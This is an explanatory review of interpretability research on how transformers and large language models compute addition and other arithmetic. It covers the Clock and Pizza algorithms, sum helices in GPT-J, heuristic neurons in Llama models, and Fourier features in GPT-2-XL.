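Researchers first found this method in networks trained only on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. For example, 60 + 70 is 17 when the modulus is 113. Modular addition wraps around, so a circle is a natural way to represent it.

These networks attracted interest because of grokking, in which a network first learns only its training examples and much later begins to answer new ones correctly. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) studied it mostly in a toy model that adds the learned vectors for two numbers and passes the result to a decoder. In one trained example with two-dimensional vectors, the midpoint between two numbers' vectors gave their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark credit Liu and colleagues with discovering that one-layer transformers generalise on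 modular addition when they learn circular representations.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the procedure in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They studied a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113 (*A Toy Model of Universality*, 2023). The network saw only 30% of the possible pairs during training but learned to answer all the others correctly (*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, 2026), which it could not have done by memorising pairs. Nanda and colleagues found that it represents the operands as sines and cosines and combines them using trigonometric identities. They checked this by examining the network's weights and activations and by ablating individual waves.

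They also found that grokking is less sudden than the network's outputs suggest. The network first memorises its training examples, then gradually forms the trigonometric circuit alongside the memorised answers, and finally removes those answers.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the networks used three to eight frequencies. One frequency would be enough in theory, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* points out that neighbouring answers would then have almost the same score. The Clock algorithm was first called the "Fourier multiplication algorithm", after the products in the trigonometric identities it uses.

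The version proposed for language models differs from the small network's in two ways. First, each circle in the small network gives all 113 numbers separate positions because 113 is prime, and the additional circles only make the answer clearer. In a language model, the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 contain information only about the last digit. Second, ordinary sums don't wrap around at a fixed number, so the language model also needs a line or some other record of size.

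### The Pizza algorithm

A network can represent numbers on a circle without using the Clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), who named the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many small transformers on addition modulo 59 and found that some used a different method, which they called the Pizza algorithm. It starts from the sum of the two vectors, which the Clock cannot use directly.

On the T = 10 circle, the midpoint between 36 and 59 is (0, −0.59), at an angle of 270°. Other pairs whose sum ends in 5 have midpoints at 270° or, like 32 and 63, at 90°. All these midpoints lie on one line through the centre, and each last digit of the answer has its own line. The network therefore has to find the pair of opposite "pizza slices" that contains the midpoint.

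Doubling the midpoint's angle does this, because twice 270° and twice 90° both end at 180°, the position of 5. The network can double an angle with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. For a midpoint (x, y), one simple version of the calculation is

first coordinate = |x| − |y|

second coordinate = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

For 36 and 59, this gives (−0.59, 0). The direction, 180°, is correct, but the point is only 0.59 from the centre, whereas the Clock's would be at a distance of 1. Two ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones, can compute an absolute value, so the Pizza doesn't need to multiply its inputs.

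The shorter distance shows up in the logits of the two algorithms:

Clock: cos(2π(a + b − c)/T)

Pizza: |cos(π(a − b)/T)| × cos(2π(a + b − c)/T)

The additional factor depends on how far apart the two operands are on the circle, and it is zero when they are opposite each other. On the T = 10 circle, the pairs 36 + 51 and 37 + 52 both have their midpoint at the centre, although one sum ends in 7 and the other in 9. This is partly why a network that uses the Pizza algorithm needs several circles, since a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another.

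Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the algorithms apart. They compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was held constant and so could not supply products. The logit of the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between the operands in the constant-attention network, as expected from the Pizza algorithm, but not in the standard network. They then reduced the constant-attention network to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

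Zhong and colleagues could also move networks between the two algorithms by adjusting how much of the normal attention the networks kept. Networks tended to use the Clock when attention was strong and the Pizza when it was weak, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch to the Clock. The researchers think some networks in between may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

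By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers in the study had circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. If networks trained on the same small task can arrive at such different solutions, finding the Clock in one of them is weak evidence that a large language model uses it too, and showing that it does requires evidence from the language model itself.

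### The sum helix in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock in GPT-J by modelling the residual stream at the last position, the "=" sign. They used the same patching test as for the operands, with helices for a, b and the sum a + b, separately and together.

At some layers, the nine-dimensional helix for a + b alone had more effect on the answer than a PCA reconstruction that keeps 27 dimensions of the real vector. For 36 + 59, nine coordinates calculated from the number 95 can replace the vector at "=", and the later layers still produce the answer. The same helix also fits the last position in Pythia-6.9B and, less well, in Llama3.1-8B.

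Kantamneni and Tegmark consider this compelling evidence for the Clock, because computing the sum helix is the central step of the algorithm. It is strong evidence about the form in which GPT-J holds the answer, but weaker evidence about how the model computes it. A Pizza network would produce points in the same directions, only closer to the centre for some pairs. A collection of neurons with separate rules could also produce the sum helix if, for example, the neuron that fires for sums ending in 5 wrote to the matching point on the T = 10 circle. One could look for the Pizza in GPT-J by testing whether the circles shrink when the operands are far apart, but the formulas that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted contain no term for a − b.

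### Building the sum and writing it out

To find which parts of GPT-J produce the sum helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the output of each of the 11 important MLPs with a fitted helix for a + b and measured how much of that MLP's effect remained. They also used path patching to measure how much of each MLP's effect was direct.

From MLP 14 to MLP 18, the sum helix fitted each MLP's output increasingly well, and most of the output's effect on the logits was indirect. At MLP 19, the helix fitted less well and more of the effect was direct. "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" concludes that MLPs 14 to 18 build the sum helix and that MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into a preference for the token "95".

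Attention seems to play only a small part in building the sum in GPT-J. When Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled each of the 20 most important heads as either passing on the operands or outputting the sum, they recovered 70% of the heads' effect. Allowing four heads to do both raised this to almost 80%. So if GPT-J multiplies coordinates, it probably does so mainly in its MLPs, whereas attention could supply the products in the small transformers.

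### What the neurons receive

The MLPs' outputs don't show which inputs they use, so Kantamneni and Tegmark examined individual neurons. Patching every neuron in GPT-J would have taken too much computation, so they estimated each one's effect from gradients, which measure how much a small change in the neuron would change the answer. They then kept the 4,587 most influential neurons, about 1% of the total, and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. The model still completed 80% of the prompts. Almost three quarters of the neurons they kept belong to the 11 important MLPs.

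The neurons' preactivations varied periodically with a, b and a + b. The most common periods for a + b were 2, 5, 10 and 100, the same four as in the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled each preactivation with one formula:

preactivation(a, b) = sum over t = a, b, a + b of [ c(t) × t + sum over T = 2, 5, 10, 100 of c(T, t) × cos(2π(t − d(T, t))/T) ]

The values c set the strength of each part, and the values d shift the waves. The formula has 27 adjustable values per neuron to describe its response to 10,000 different sums, so it has little freedom to fit arbitrary patterns. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the real preactivations with the fitted ones and kept all other neurons at their averages, the model reached about 75% of the performance that the real preactivations gave. The formula also tended to fit the more influential neurons better.

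The fits show the same change at layer 19. The neurons' preactivations depend mainly on the waves for a and b in the earlier MLPs, and mainly on the waves for a + b in the later ones. About 700 of the 4,587 neurons account for 80% of the direct effect on the logits, and 84% of these are after layer 18.

This is the best evidence for the Clock in GPT-J, because it connects the inputs of MLPs 14 to 18, the operand waves, to their output, the sum helix. But a preactivation is only a weighted sum, so it cannot contain the products that the identities require. Those products would have to arise from the nonlinear function that each neuron applies afterwards, and from the way many neurons' outputs combine.

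Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that step. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities, but they write that they don't know the exact mechanism. They add that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate the multiplication in their small transformers either. The evidence therefore supports the claim that GPT-J turns two helices into a third, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the Clock's formula, something like the Pizza, or a less regular combination of neurons.

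### Why not add along the line?

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that a model would use circles, even though adding along a line needs no multiplication, because the line would have to be extremely precise. In their test, described earlier, adding along GPT-J's own number line gave far less accurate answers than GPT-J itself did.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" conjectures that the circles work as an error-correcting code, in which redundant information protects the answer from noise. It compares this to people adding with decimal digits rather than a slide rule, on which a small misreading gives a wrong result.

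They call the test preliminary, and it covers only one line, which they fitted to the number vectors after the first layer. GPT-J could not add accurately with that line, but training might have produced a better one. Feucht and colleagues support the idea of redundancy more directly. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found two neurons that respond to whether a sum is odd or even. When they set both to zero during questions about months, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, as we would expect if the T = 2 circle helps to separate adjacent numbers.

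### The weaker result in Llama

Of the three models, Llama3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers most accurately, at 98.0% compared with 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia-6.9B. The evidence for the Clock is also weakest in Llama3.1-8B. The helix fits its operands well, but in an Alignment Forum post Subhash Kantamneni describes the helix for a + b as a "considerably worse fit" at the last position.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's gated neurons allow it to use methods other than the Clock. They also note that the Llama3-8B neurons Nikankin and colleagues describe show different patterns from those they saw in GPT-J. The explanation is plausible but untested, and a little surprising, because gated neurons can multiply directly, which should make the Clock easier to implement. In the post, Kantamneni thinks language models probably combine several algorithms, and the paper also allows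 that the Clock may be one of them. *Modular Arithmetic* offers a rival description of the computation, with separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits, and notes that there is still no unified understanding.

Feucht and colleagues later found clearer evidence of addition on circles in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a method to locate the directions in the residual stream that determine the sum. They then selected the 28 neurons in layer 18's MLP (about 0.2% of the total) whose output vectors overlap most with those directions.

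The model relies heavily on these 28 neurons for addition. On sums of numbers from 1 to 100, the intact model was right 94.6% of the time. Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy to 24.1%. Setting every other neuron in that MLP to zero instead reduced it only to 86.4%. Most of the additional errors came from sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues think their cutoff, which they chose by eye, may have excluded some neurons with long periods.

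All 28 neurons were periodic, although none had been selected for that. They fell into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group wrote to the circle with its own period. Each neuron's output is an arrow along a fixed line, and the neuron's activation sets the arrow's length and which way it points along that line. The arrows in a group add up to one that points roughly to the angle of the answer. For example, for 18 + 4, the arrows on the T = 10 circle combine to point towards 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix lacks the periods 20 and 50, which may explain some of its poor fit to the sum in this model.

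Feucht and colleagues tried to steer the model to a different sum by changing the angles on the circles in layer 18. They had to make the circles ten times larger than normal to get a reliable effect. They take this to mean that later computation does not depend on these features alone.

Their study also comes closer to finding the multiplication. If one of a gated neuron's two weighted sums depended on the first operand and the other on the second, the neuron's activation would be a product like those in the identities. In questions about the time of day, such as "four hours after 18:00", 17 of the 28 neurons were divided roughly this way. In plain sums such as "36+59=", none were, and both halves of every neuron responded to both numbers. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the operands may already be partly combined before they reach this MLP. If so, some of the addition happens before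 layer 18, in components whose role in it they did not trace.

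## How single neurons act as arithmetic rules

Feucht and colleagues chose their 28 neurons by the directions those neurons write to. Nikankin and colleagues instead looked for the single neurons with the most effect on Llama3-8B's answers, recorded which problems make each one fire, and found that most of them fit a short rule. In their running example, 226 − 68 = 158, neuron 12439 in layer 24 is highly active. It is also highly active on other subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

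### A pattern to detect and a vector to add

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) introduced this way of describing a neuron in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They call a neuron's input weights its key, which determines when the neuron fires, and its fixed output vector its value, which determines what it then adds to the residual stream.

The logit lens translates a value into scores for tokens. If u(158) is the vector with which the model scores the token "158", then the neuron changes the logit of 158 directly by about

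activation × (value · u(158))

This is approximate because the model rescales the stream before it computes the logits.

Geva and colleagues tested whether keys respond to patterns that people can recognise, using 160 randomly chosen neurons from a 16-layer language model. For each neuron, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron, for example, responded to text that ends in a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7".

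The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues compared the token that each value promotes most with the token that actually followed the neuron's most activating text. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers they matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. A single neuron also rarely determined a layer's prediction. Hundreds were active in each layer at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it.

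This view is easier to test on arithmetic than on ordinary text, because a researcher can run the model on every pair of numbers below 300 and see exactly which pairs make a neuron fire.

Llama's gated neurons don't have a single key, because their activation is the product of two weighted sums. Nikankin and colleagues use that product as the activation and keep the rest of the description the same. When the product is negative, the neuron lowers the scores it would otherwise raise.

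### Finding the important neurons

Nikankin and colleagues looked for the neurons that matter in layers 16 to 31, where probes can read the result. They patched neurons one at a time at the last position and ranked those in each layer by their average effect on the answer. Very few had a large effect. The circuit still had high faithfulness when they kept only the top 200 neurons in each of these layers, about 1.5% of the total, and replaced the activations of the others with averages. They left the MLPs in the first half of the network whole, so the 1.5% applies only to the second half.

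Nikankin and colleagues repeated the ranking for each operator, which gave four sets of 3,200 neurons. For each pair of operators, they divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one, and the average was 54%. They take this as a sign that many important neurons are specific to one operator, and they analyse the four sets separately. But two sets of 3,200 with an overlap of 54% have about 2,240 neurons in common, so each operator shares about 70% of its set with the other.

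### Five families of rules

Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activations of the important neurons against the two operands and looked for regularities. They sorted the ones they could identify into five families:

| Family | When the neuron fires | Versions tested | Example in Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | A number lies in a certain interval | Intervals of length 10, 30, 50 or 100 (2, 10 or 100 for division) | Layer 24, neuron 12439: subtractions with a result from 150 to 180 |
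| Modulo | A number leaves a certain remainder | Division by 2 to 9, 11, 13 or 15 | Layer 29, neuron 1647: subtractions with a result divisible by 8 |
| Pattern | A number's digits fit a template | Three-digit templates in which a dot stands for any digit | Layer 31, neuron 2919: sums that fit .6. or .64 |
| Identical operands | Both operands are the same | One version | Layer 30, neuron 8806: subtractions such as 68 − 68, with 0 promoted |
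| Multi-result | The answer belongs to a small set of unrelated numbers | Sets of two to four results, for division only | Layer 24, neuron 9306: quotients of 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

The first three families can apply to an operand or to the result. Templates pad shorter numbers with leading zeros, so 95 counts as 095. There is no modulo rule for division by 10, because a template such as ..5 already matches every number that ends in 5.

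One problem usually fits many rules. In 36 + 59 = 95, the first operand is even, and the result is between 90 and 120, is divisible by 5, and fits the templates ..5 and .9. No single rule here is enough to produce the answer. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) makes this part of its definition, calling a rule a heuristic only if it relies on simple cues and does not give the correct result over the full range of inputs.

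Nikankin and colleagues also distinguish direct from indirect heuristics. A direct heuristic depends on both operands and promotes the answers that fit it. For example, neuron 9208 in layer 31 fires for sums from 240 to 270, and the ten numbers it promotes most are 250 to 259.

An indirect heuristic depends on a single operand, so the neuron cannot yet favour the right answer. The neuron's value often contains information for later layers. Neuron 1463 in layer 17 fires when an operand leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5. Of the ten numbers it promotes most strongly, nine end in 2. If both operands left that remainder, their sum would leave a remainder of 4, so the neuron is not promoting the sum. It seems to pass on a property of the operand that later neurons can use.

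### How a neuron gets its label

Nikankin and colleagues automated the matching of neurons to rules. For the neuron in layer 24 and the rule "the result of the subtraction is between 150 and 180", the procedure works like this:

1. Run the model on every subtraction with operands from 0 to 300 and a result of at least zero. Record the neuron's activation in a grid that has one cell for each pair of operands. The active cells for this rule form a diagonal band, because 226 − 68 and 227 − 69 have the same result.
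2. Apply the logit lens to the neuron's value to get a score for each number from 0 to 999. Arrange these scores in a second grid of the same shape, so that the cell for 226 and 68 contains the score for 158.
3. Multiply the two grids cell by cell. The product estimates how much the neuron promotes the correct answer to each problem.
4. List the problems that fit the rule and count them. There are 4,216 here, and this number is called k.
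5. List the k problems with the highest values in the product grid.
6. Count the problems that appear in both lists and divide by k. If the result is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the label.

For indirect heuristics, the procedure skips steps 2 and 3 and uses only the activations, because the neuron's value doesn't have to contain the answer. The researchers repeat the procedure for every neuron and every rule, and one neuron can receive several labels.

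Nobody knows the true function of each neuron, so Nikankin and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.6 after estimating by hand how many labels would be wrong, and how many they would miss, at different values. This threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. About 9% of all subtractions fit the rule for the range 150 to 180, so a neuron unrelated to that range would match about 9% of the list by chance, compared with about 50% for a neuron unrelated to whether the first operand is even. A label for a broad rule is therefore weaker evidence about what the neuron does.

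The list of rules is also coarse. The procedure doesn't test every possible interval, so a neuron that fires when the second operand is between 105 and 205 would get the label "100 to 200".

### How much the labels cover

For each operator, the procedure gave at least one label to 91% of the 3,200 important neurons. Nikankin and colleagues inspected the rest and found no clear pattern.

The percentage depends heavily on which rules are on the list. *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of matching to the 320 neurons with the most effect on addition in Llama3-8B. Its list contained only rules about one digit of the result, such as a last digit of 6 or a middle digit of 3, and 66 of the 320 neurons, about 20%, matched any of them. Setting all 320 to zero reduced the model's accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while setting 320 random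 neurons to zero had no effect.

Du and colleagues conclude that a neuron's highest activations give an incomplete picture of its function. Their shorter list of rules must account for some of the difference, because it leaves out operands, ranges and most remainders. But their conclusion is also supported by a linear classifier they trained to predict each digit of the sum from the activations of the 320 neurons, which was right more than 90% of the time for every digit. Together, the neurons contain almost complete information about the digits, although most of them would fail the test for any single digit.

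*Modular Arithmetic* offers another interpretation of the labels, suggesting that a heuristic neuron may be a rough, single-neuron version of a larger circuit for one digit position. The paper examines the neurons in layers 15 to 24 of the same model whose activations best separate the values of one digit of the result. Many of these neurons showed the same kinds of patterns that Nikankin and colleagues describe. The study was small and relied on visual inspection, and the paper calls its results preliminary.

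Nikankin and colleagues chose the five families by eye, so the rules are ones that people find natural, and they acknowledge that the model may divide up the problem differently. They would prefer a method that finds the rules without human judgement. They studied models whose tokens can contain several digits, and they note that models with one token per digit might work differently.

A label also doesn't explain how the neuron detects its pattern. If a neuron fires when the result is between 150 and 180, something must have computed that result, at least roughly. The neuron might compute it from the two operands. But probes can decode the answer in Llama3-8B from layer 16 onward, so a neuron in layer 24 might only be responding to a result that is already in the residual stream.

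Nikankin and colleagues show four randomly chosen neurons as examples for addition. The two with operand rules are in layers 16 and 17, and the two with result rules are in layer 31. This order resembles the one that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J, where earlier neurons depend mainly on the operands and later ones on the sum. However, four neurons are too few to establish a trend, and one subtraction neuron in layer 16 already has a result rule.

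### Removing neurons by their rule

If the labels are right, removing the neurons for a rule should lower the model's accuracy more on problems that fit the rule than on other problems. Nikankin and colleagues tested this in two ways.

In the first experiment, they took one rule at a time and set all the neurons with that label to zero. They then measured accuracy on 100 problems that fit the rule and 100 that did not, all of which the intact model could solve. For instance, 226 − 68 fits the rule "the first operand is even", and 227 − 68 does not. Accuracy on the problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on the other problems was less affected on average, though not for every rule.

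The model thus still solved about two thirds of the problems whose rule had been removed. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. First, some neurons fire for only some of the problems that fit their rule, which the threshold of 0.6 allows. Second, each problem fits several unrelated rules, so when one group of neurons is removed, the others still promote the correct answer.

The second experiment tested the second of these reasons. For each problem, Nikankin and colleagues used the operands and the correct result to work out which rules the problem fits. They then removed the neurons that best matched those rules, up to a fixed number. As a control, they removed the same number of neurons, chosen at random from those associated with rules the problem does not fit. In all four models they studied, the targeted removal reduced accuracy much more than the control did. In Pythia-6.9B, removing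 25 targeted neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

The control makes this strong evidence that the labels are at least partly correct. All the neurons compared were important for arithmetic, so the difference must come from whether a neuron's rule matches the problem. The researchers could predict which neurons a problem depends on by looking only at its numbers.

The experiments provide less support for the claim that the rules form an unordered bag. The neurons are spread over 16 layers, and those in later layers can use the output of earlier ones. An indirect heuristic can affect the answer only through these later neurons. Knocking out a neuron removes both its direct effect on the logits and its effect on later neurons, so the knockouts cannot distinguish a collection of independent rules from a sequence of steps, each made up of many such neurons.

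### Changing one digit of the answer

Knocking out neurons can only show that the model gets worse. Du and colleagues tried to change one specific answer into another. They ranked the 320 neurons by importance for each digit, using the weights of their linear classifier. To change a sum's last digit from 6 to 7, they set the top 50 neurons for 6 to zero, then set the top 50 for 7 to their average activations on sums ending in 7.

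For 120 + 16, a successful edit makes the model answer 137 instead of 136. Averaged over all pairs of digits, the edit worked in 81.4% of cases for the last digit and 68.1% for the tens digit. It worked in only 39.0% of cases for the hundreds digit, even with 100 neurons. These successes are more specific evidence than a drop in accuracy would be, because damage to the network would rarely produce the intended digit.

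Edits between distant digits were generally harder than edits between neighbours. Changing a final 0 to 2 worked 95.2% of the time, but changing it to 4 worked only 29.9% of the time. Du and colleagues suspect a connection to the helix, and their results for 0 and 9 support this. Changing a final 9 to 0 worked in 99.4% of cases and the reverse in 93.4%, so the two digits behave like neighbours, as they are on a circle but not on a line. If each of the ten digits had its own independent rule, there would be no reason to expect this.

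The edits were less reliable in other models. For the last digit, the average success rate was 49.4% in Llama3.2-3B and 42.3% in Llama3-70B.

### The same problem in symbols, words and code

All of these experiments used bare prompts such as "226-68=". *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) examines whether the same neurons solve the problem when it appears as a word problem or as Python code, using Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B.

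The format of a problem can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Llama-3-8B solved 75.4% of multiplications written in symbols, 96.9% in code and 65.3% in word problems. Llama-3.2-1B solved 21.0%, 73.3% and 48.2%. Either the model uses different neurons for each format, or it uses the same neurons and they don't work properly in some formats.

Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons separately for each format, using problems the model solved correctly. They estimated each neuron's effect from gradients, then used activation patching to measure the effect of the 2,000 best candidates per layer. They call the neurons that ranked highly in all three formats the shared circuit. For addition in Llama-3-8B, this circuit has 784 neurons.

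If this circuit comes from the top 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, as the method implies, it contains about a quarter of the neurons on each format's list. Three random lists of that length would have fewer than one neuron in common, so the overlap is not due to chance. But most of the neurons on each list are missing from at least one of the others. The lists shared the largest proportion of their neurons when Naganna and colleagues kept only the top 50 to 100 per layer, which suggests that the formats share many of their highest-ranked neurons, while lower-ranked neurons are more specific to a format.

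The researchers tested this core of shared neurons by keeping only those neurons in the late MLPs, and then by removing only them. For addition and subtraction, shared neurons drawn from the top 100 to 500 per layer restored nearly full performance. Removing them quickly destroyed performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The researchers left attention and all layers before layer 16 intact, so these tests concern only the last stage of the computation.

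### Repairing failures across formats

Naganna and colleagues studied problems that a model solves in one format but not in another, such as a sum it gets right in code and wrong in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one and changed nothing else. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers, using neurons from the top 50 per layer. For multiplication, it corrected 80% to 85%. For division, it corrected about 90% when the activations came from word problems, and the rate varied more when they came from code. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost no answers.

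Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model fails in one format because a shared circuit has the wrong activations, not because it uses a different circuit. The experiment does show that these neurons' outputs mean the same thing in every format, because the later layers can use activations from code to answer a problem in symbols.

This is weaker evidence about what causes the failures. In Llama-3-8B, layer 19 was the first layer where probes could read the answer in more than half of cases, in all three formats. The copied activations come from layers 16 and later, so many of them probably already carry the correct answer. Copying them would repair the output regardless of what had gone wrong earlier, even if the failure was in a part of the network that only one format uses.

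### Do the neurons follow the same rules?

Naganna and colleagues then applied the labelling procedure to the shared neurons, separately in each format. They grouped the labels into families according to the kind of rule and the number it applies to. These are the counts for addition in the three models:

| Family | 8B symbols | 8B code | 8B words | 3B symbols | 3B code | 3B words | 1B symbols | 1B code | 1B words |
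|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result pattern | 808 | 800 | 758 | 631 | 691 | 643 | 124 | 160 | 87 |
| Result modulo | 596 | 606 | 558 | 490 | 552 | 536 | 166 | 183 | 175 |
| Result range | 387 | 389 | 411 | 247 | 350 | 312 | 92 | 151 | 71 |
| Operand pattern | 222 | 226 | 292 | 170 | 147 | 202 | 147 | 160 | 228 |
| Operand range | 167 | 96 | 175 | 189 | 74 | 119 | 78 | 45 | 129 |
| Both operands, range | 63 | 61 | 61 | 54 | 55 | 56 | 20 | 32 | 12 |
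| Both operands, modulo | 22 | 34 | 40 | 15 | 20 | 24 | 18 | 16 | 19 |
| Result value | 22 | 28 | 32 | 5 | 32 | 23 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Operand modulo | 17 | 11 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 22 | 36 |
| Operand value | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Identical operands | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Value" means the neuron responds to one exact number. The counts are apparently of labels rather than neurons, since 808 is more than the 784 neurons in the shared circuit. A neuron that matches both .6. and .64 would count twice.

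Rules about the result are more common in the two larger models. For problems written in symbols, they make up 79% of the labels in Llama-3-8B and 76% in Llama-3.2-3B, but only 56% in Llama-3.2-1B. The distribution of labels in Llama-3-8B changes little between formats, except that operand ranges are less common in code. In Llama-3.2-1B, word problems have noticeably more operand rules and fewer result rules than the other formats.

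Similar totals do not show that each neuron keeps its rule, because changes in individual neurons could cancel out. Naganna and colleagues therefore also compared the labels neuron by neuron. An exact match means that a neuron belongs to the same families in all three formats. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

| Operator | Shared neurons | Neurons with a label | Exact match | Exact match by chance |
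|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 784 | 594 | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| Subtraction | 803 | 761 | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Multiplication | 733 | 733 | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Division | 768 | 424 | 24.8% | 2.1% |

The average of the four exact-match rates is only 30.6%. The smaller models mostly had lower rates, down to 6.0% for division in Llama-3.2-1B. These rates are all clearly above chance, which Naganna and colleagues estimated by shuffling the labels among the neurons. But they are hard to reconcile with the statement that shared neurons "consistently belong to the same heuristic families across formats".

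Naganna and colleagues rely more on a milder measure, which divides the families that a neuron has in both of two formats by those it has in either. Its average over the operators is 0.75. Part of this agreement comes from the fact that a few families are very common. For multiplication, the observed value is 0.76, and shuffled labels already give 0.57. The gap is wider for addition, where the same test gives 0.70 compared with 0.32 for shuffled labels. (The paper's main results give 0.83 for addition, without explaining the difference.)

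The exact-match rate may understate how stable the neurons are. If a neuron's score for one rule falls from 0.61 to 0.59 between formats, the neuron can lose that family label and stop counting as a match, even though its behaviour has hardly changed. The family labels can also hide real changes. A neuron that fires for results from 90 to 120 in symbols and from 240 to 270 in code would count as a perfect match, because both rules are result ranges. Labelling the same neurons twice within one format, using different problems each time, would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

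There is therefore good evidence that the three formats share a core of important neurons, but only moderate evidence that each neuron follows the same rule in all three. The first claim applies only to the late layers. It is compatible with the failure of Mamidanna and colleagues' stripped-down model on word problems and code, because Naganna and colleagues did not alter the earlier layers and attention heads that Mamidanna and colleagues restricted. A word problem probably requires extra work to identify the operands and bring them to the last position, where many of the same neurons then help produce the answer.

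## How many small pushes give one answer, and why errors are often off by ten

On both accounts, no single neuron or wave can pick out 95. The model gets that answer only by adding many contributions together, and the way they add up makes some wrong answers more likely than others. In GPT-J, most wrong numerical answers are off by exactly ten.

### Adding up the scores

Because the residual stream is a running total, the logit of a candidate answer c is a sum too. With u(c) again as the vector the model uses to score c, it is

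logit(c) = u(c) · embedding + sum over layers of [ u(c) · attention output + u(c) · MLP output ]

(The model rescales the stream first, but by the same factor for every candidate.) Each MLP term is itself a sum of contributions from individual neurons, and these contributions are the small pushes in the heuristics account.

Only the differences between the candidates' logits affect their relative probabilities. If one logit is higher than another by d, the first token is e^d times as likely as the second. Suppose thirty neurons each raise the logit of 95 by 0.1 more than that of 85. The total difference is 3, which makes 95 about 20 times as likely as 85.

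The sum includes only each component's direct effect on the logits, so it leaves out most of the effect of GPT-J's MLPs 14 to 18.

### Rough size and exact remainder in GPT-2-XL

Zhou and colleagues examined these terms in GPT-2-XL after fine-tuning it on sums of numbers up to 260, phrased in words. The fine-tuned model answered 99.74% of new test questions correctly. Their main example was "Put together 15 and 93", whose answer is 108.

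Using the logit lens, Zhou and colleagues found that the model approaches the answer gradually. Between layers 20 and 30, its top number is rarely right but often within 10 of the correct one. Individual modules contribute in two ways. Some favour numbers close to 108, which they call approximation. Others favour all numbers that have the same remainder as 108 when divided by a given number, which they call classification. For example, the MLP in layer 33 favours even numbers, and the attention module in layer 40 favours numbers with the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 and by 10.

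They then used a Fourier transform to write each module's logits for the numbers 0 to 520 as a sum of waves. The low-frequency waves, here those with periods longer than about 10.5, follow the rough size of the answer. The strongest high-frequency waves have periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93, the sum of just the five strongest waves in the final logits is highest at 108.

The long waves don't need to be precise. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the wave of period 520 in every module's output, the model gave the wrong number 96.5% of the time, but its answers clustered around the correct one. With only the wave of period 2, the model was right about whether the answer was odd or even 99.59% of the time.

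To test the two groups of waves, they filtered the modules' outputs. They replaced each output with the closest vector that contributes nothing to the logits at the chosen frequencies. The table gives the model's accuracy afterwards:

| Modules filtered | Without low frequencies | Without high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLPs only | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

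The errors fit this split. Without low frequencies in the MLPs, the model usually got the last digit right but was off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. Without high frequencies in attention, its errors were all smaller than 6.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly approximate and attention mainly classifies. The last row of the table shows that the difference is one of degree. Removing the high frequencies from the MLPs barely lowers accuracy when attention still has them, but lowers it by another 51 percentage points when they have already been removed from attention. So the MLPs also contain information about the last digit. By the same reasoning, attention contains some information about size.

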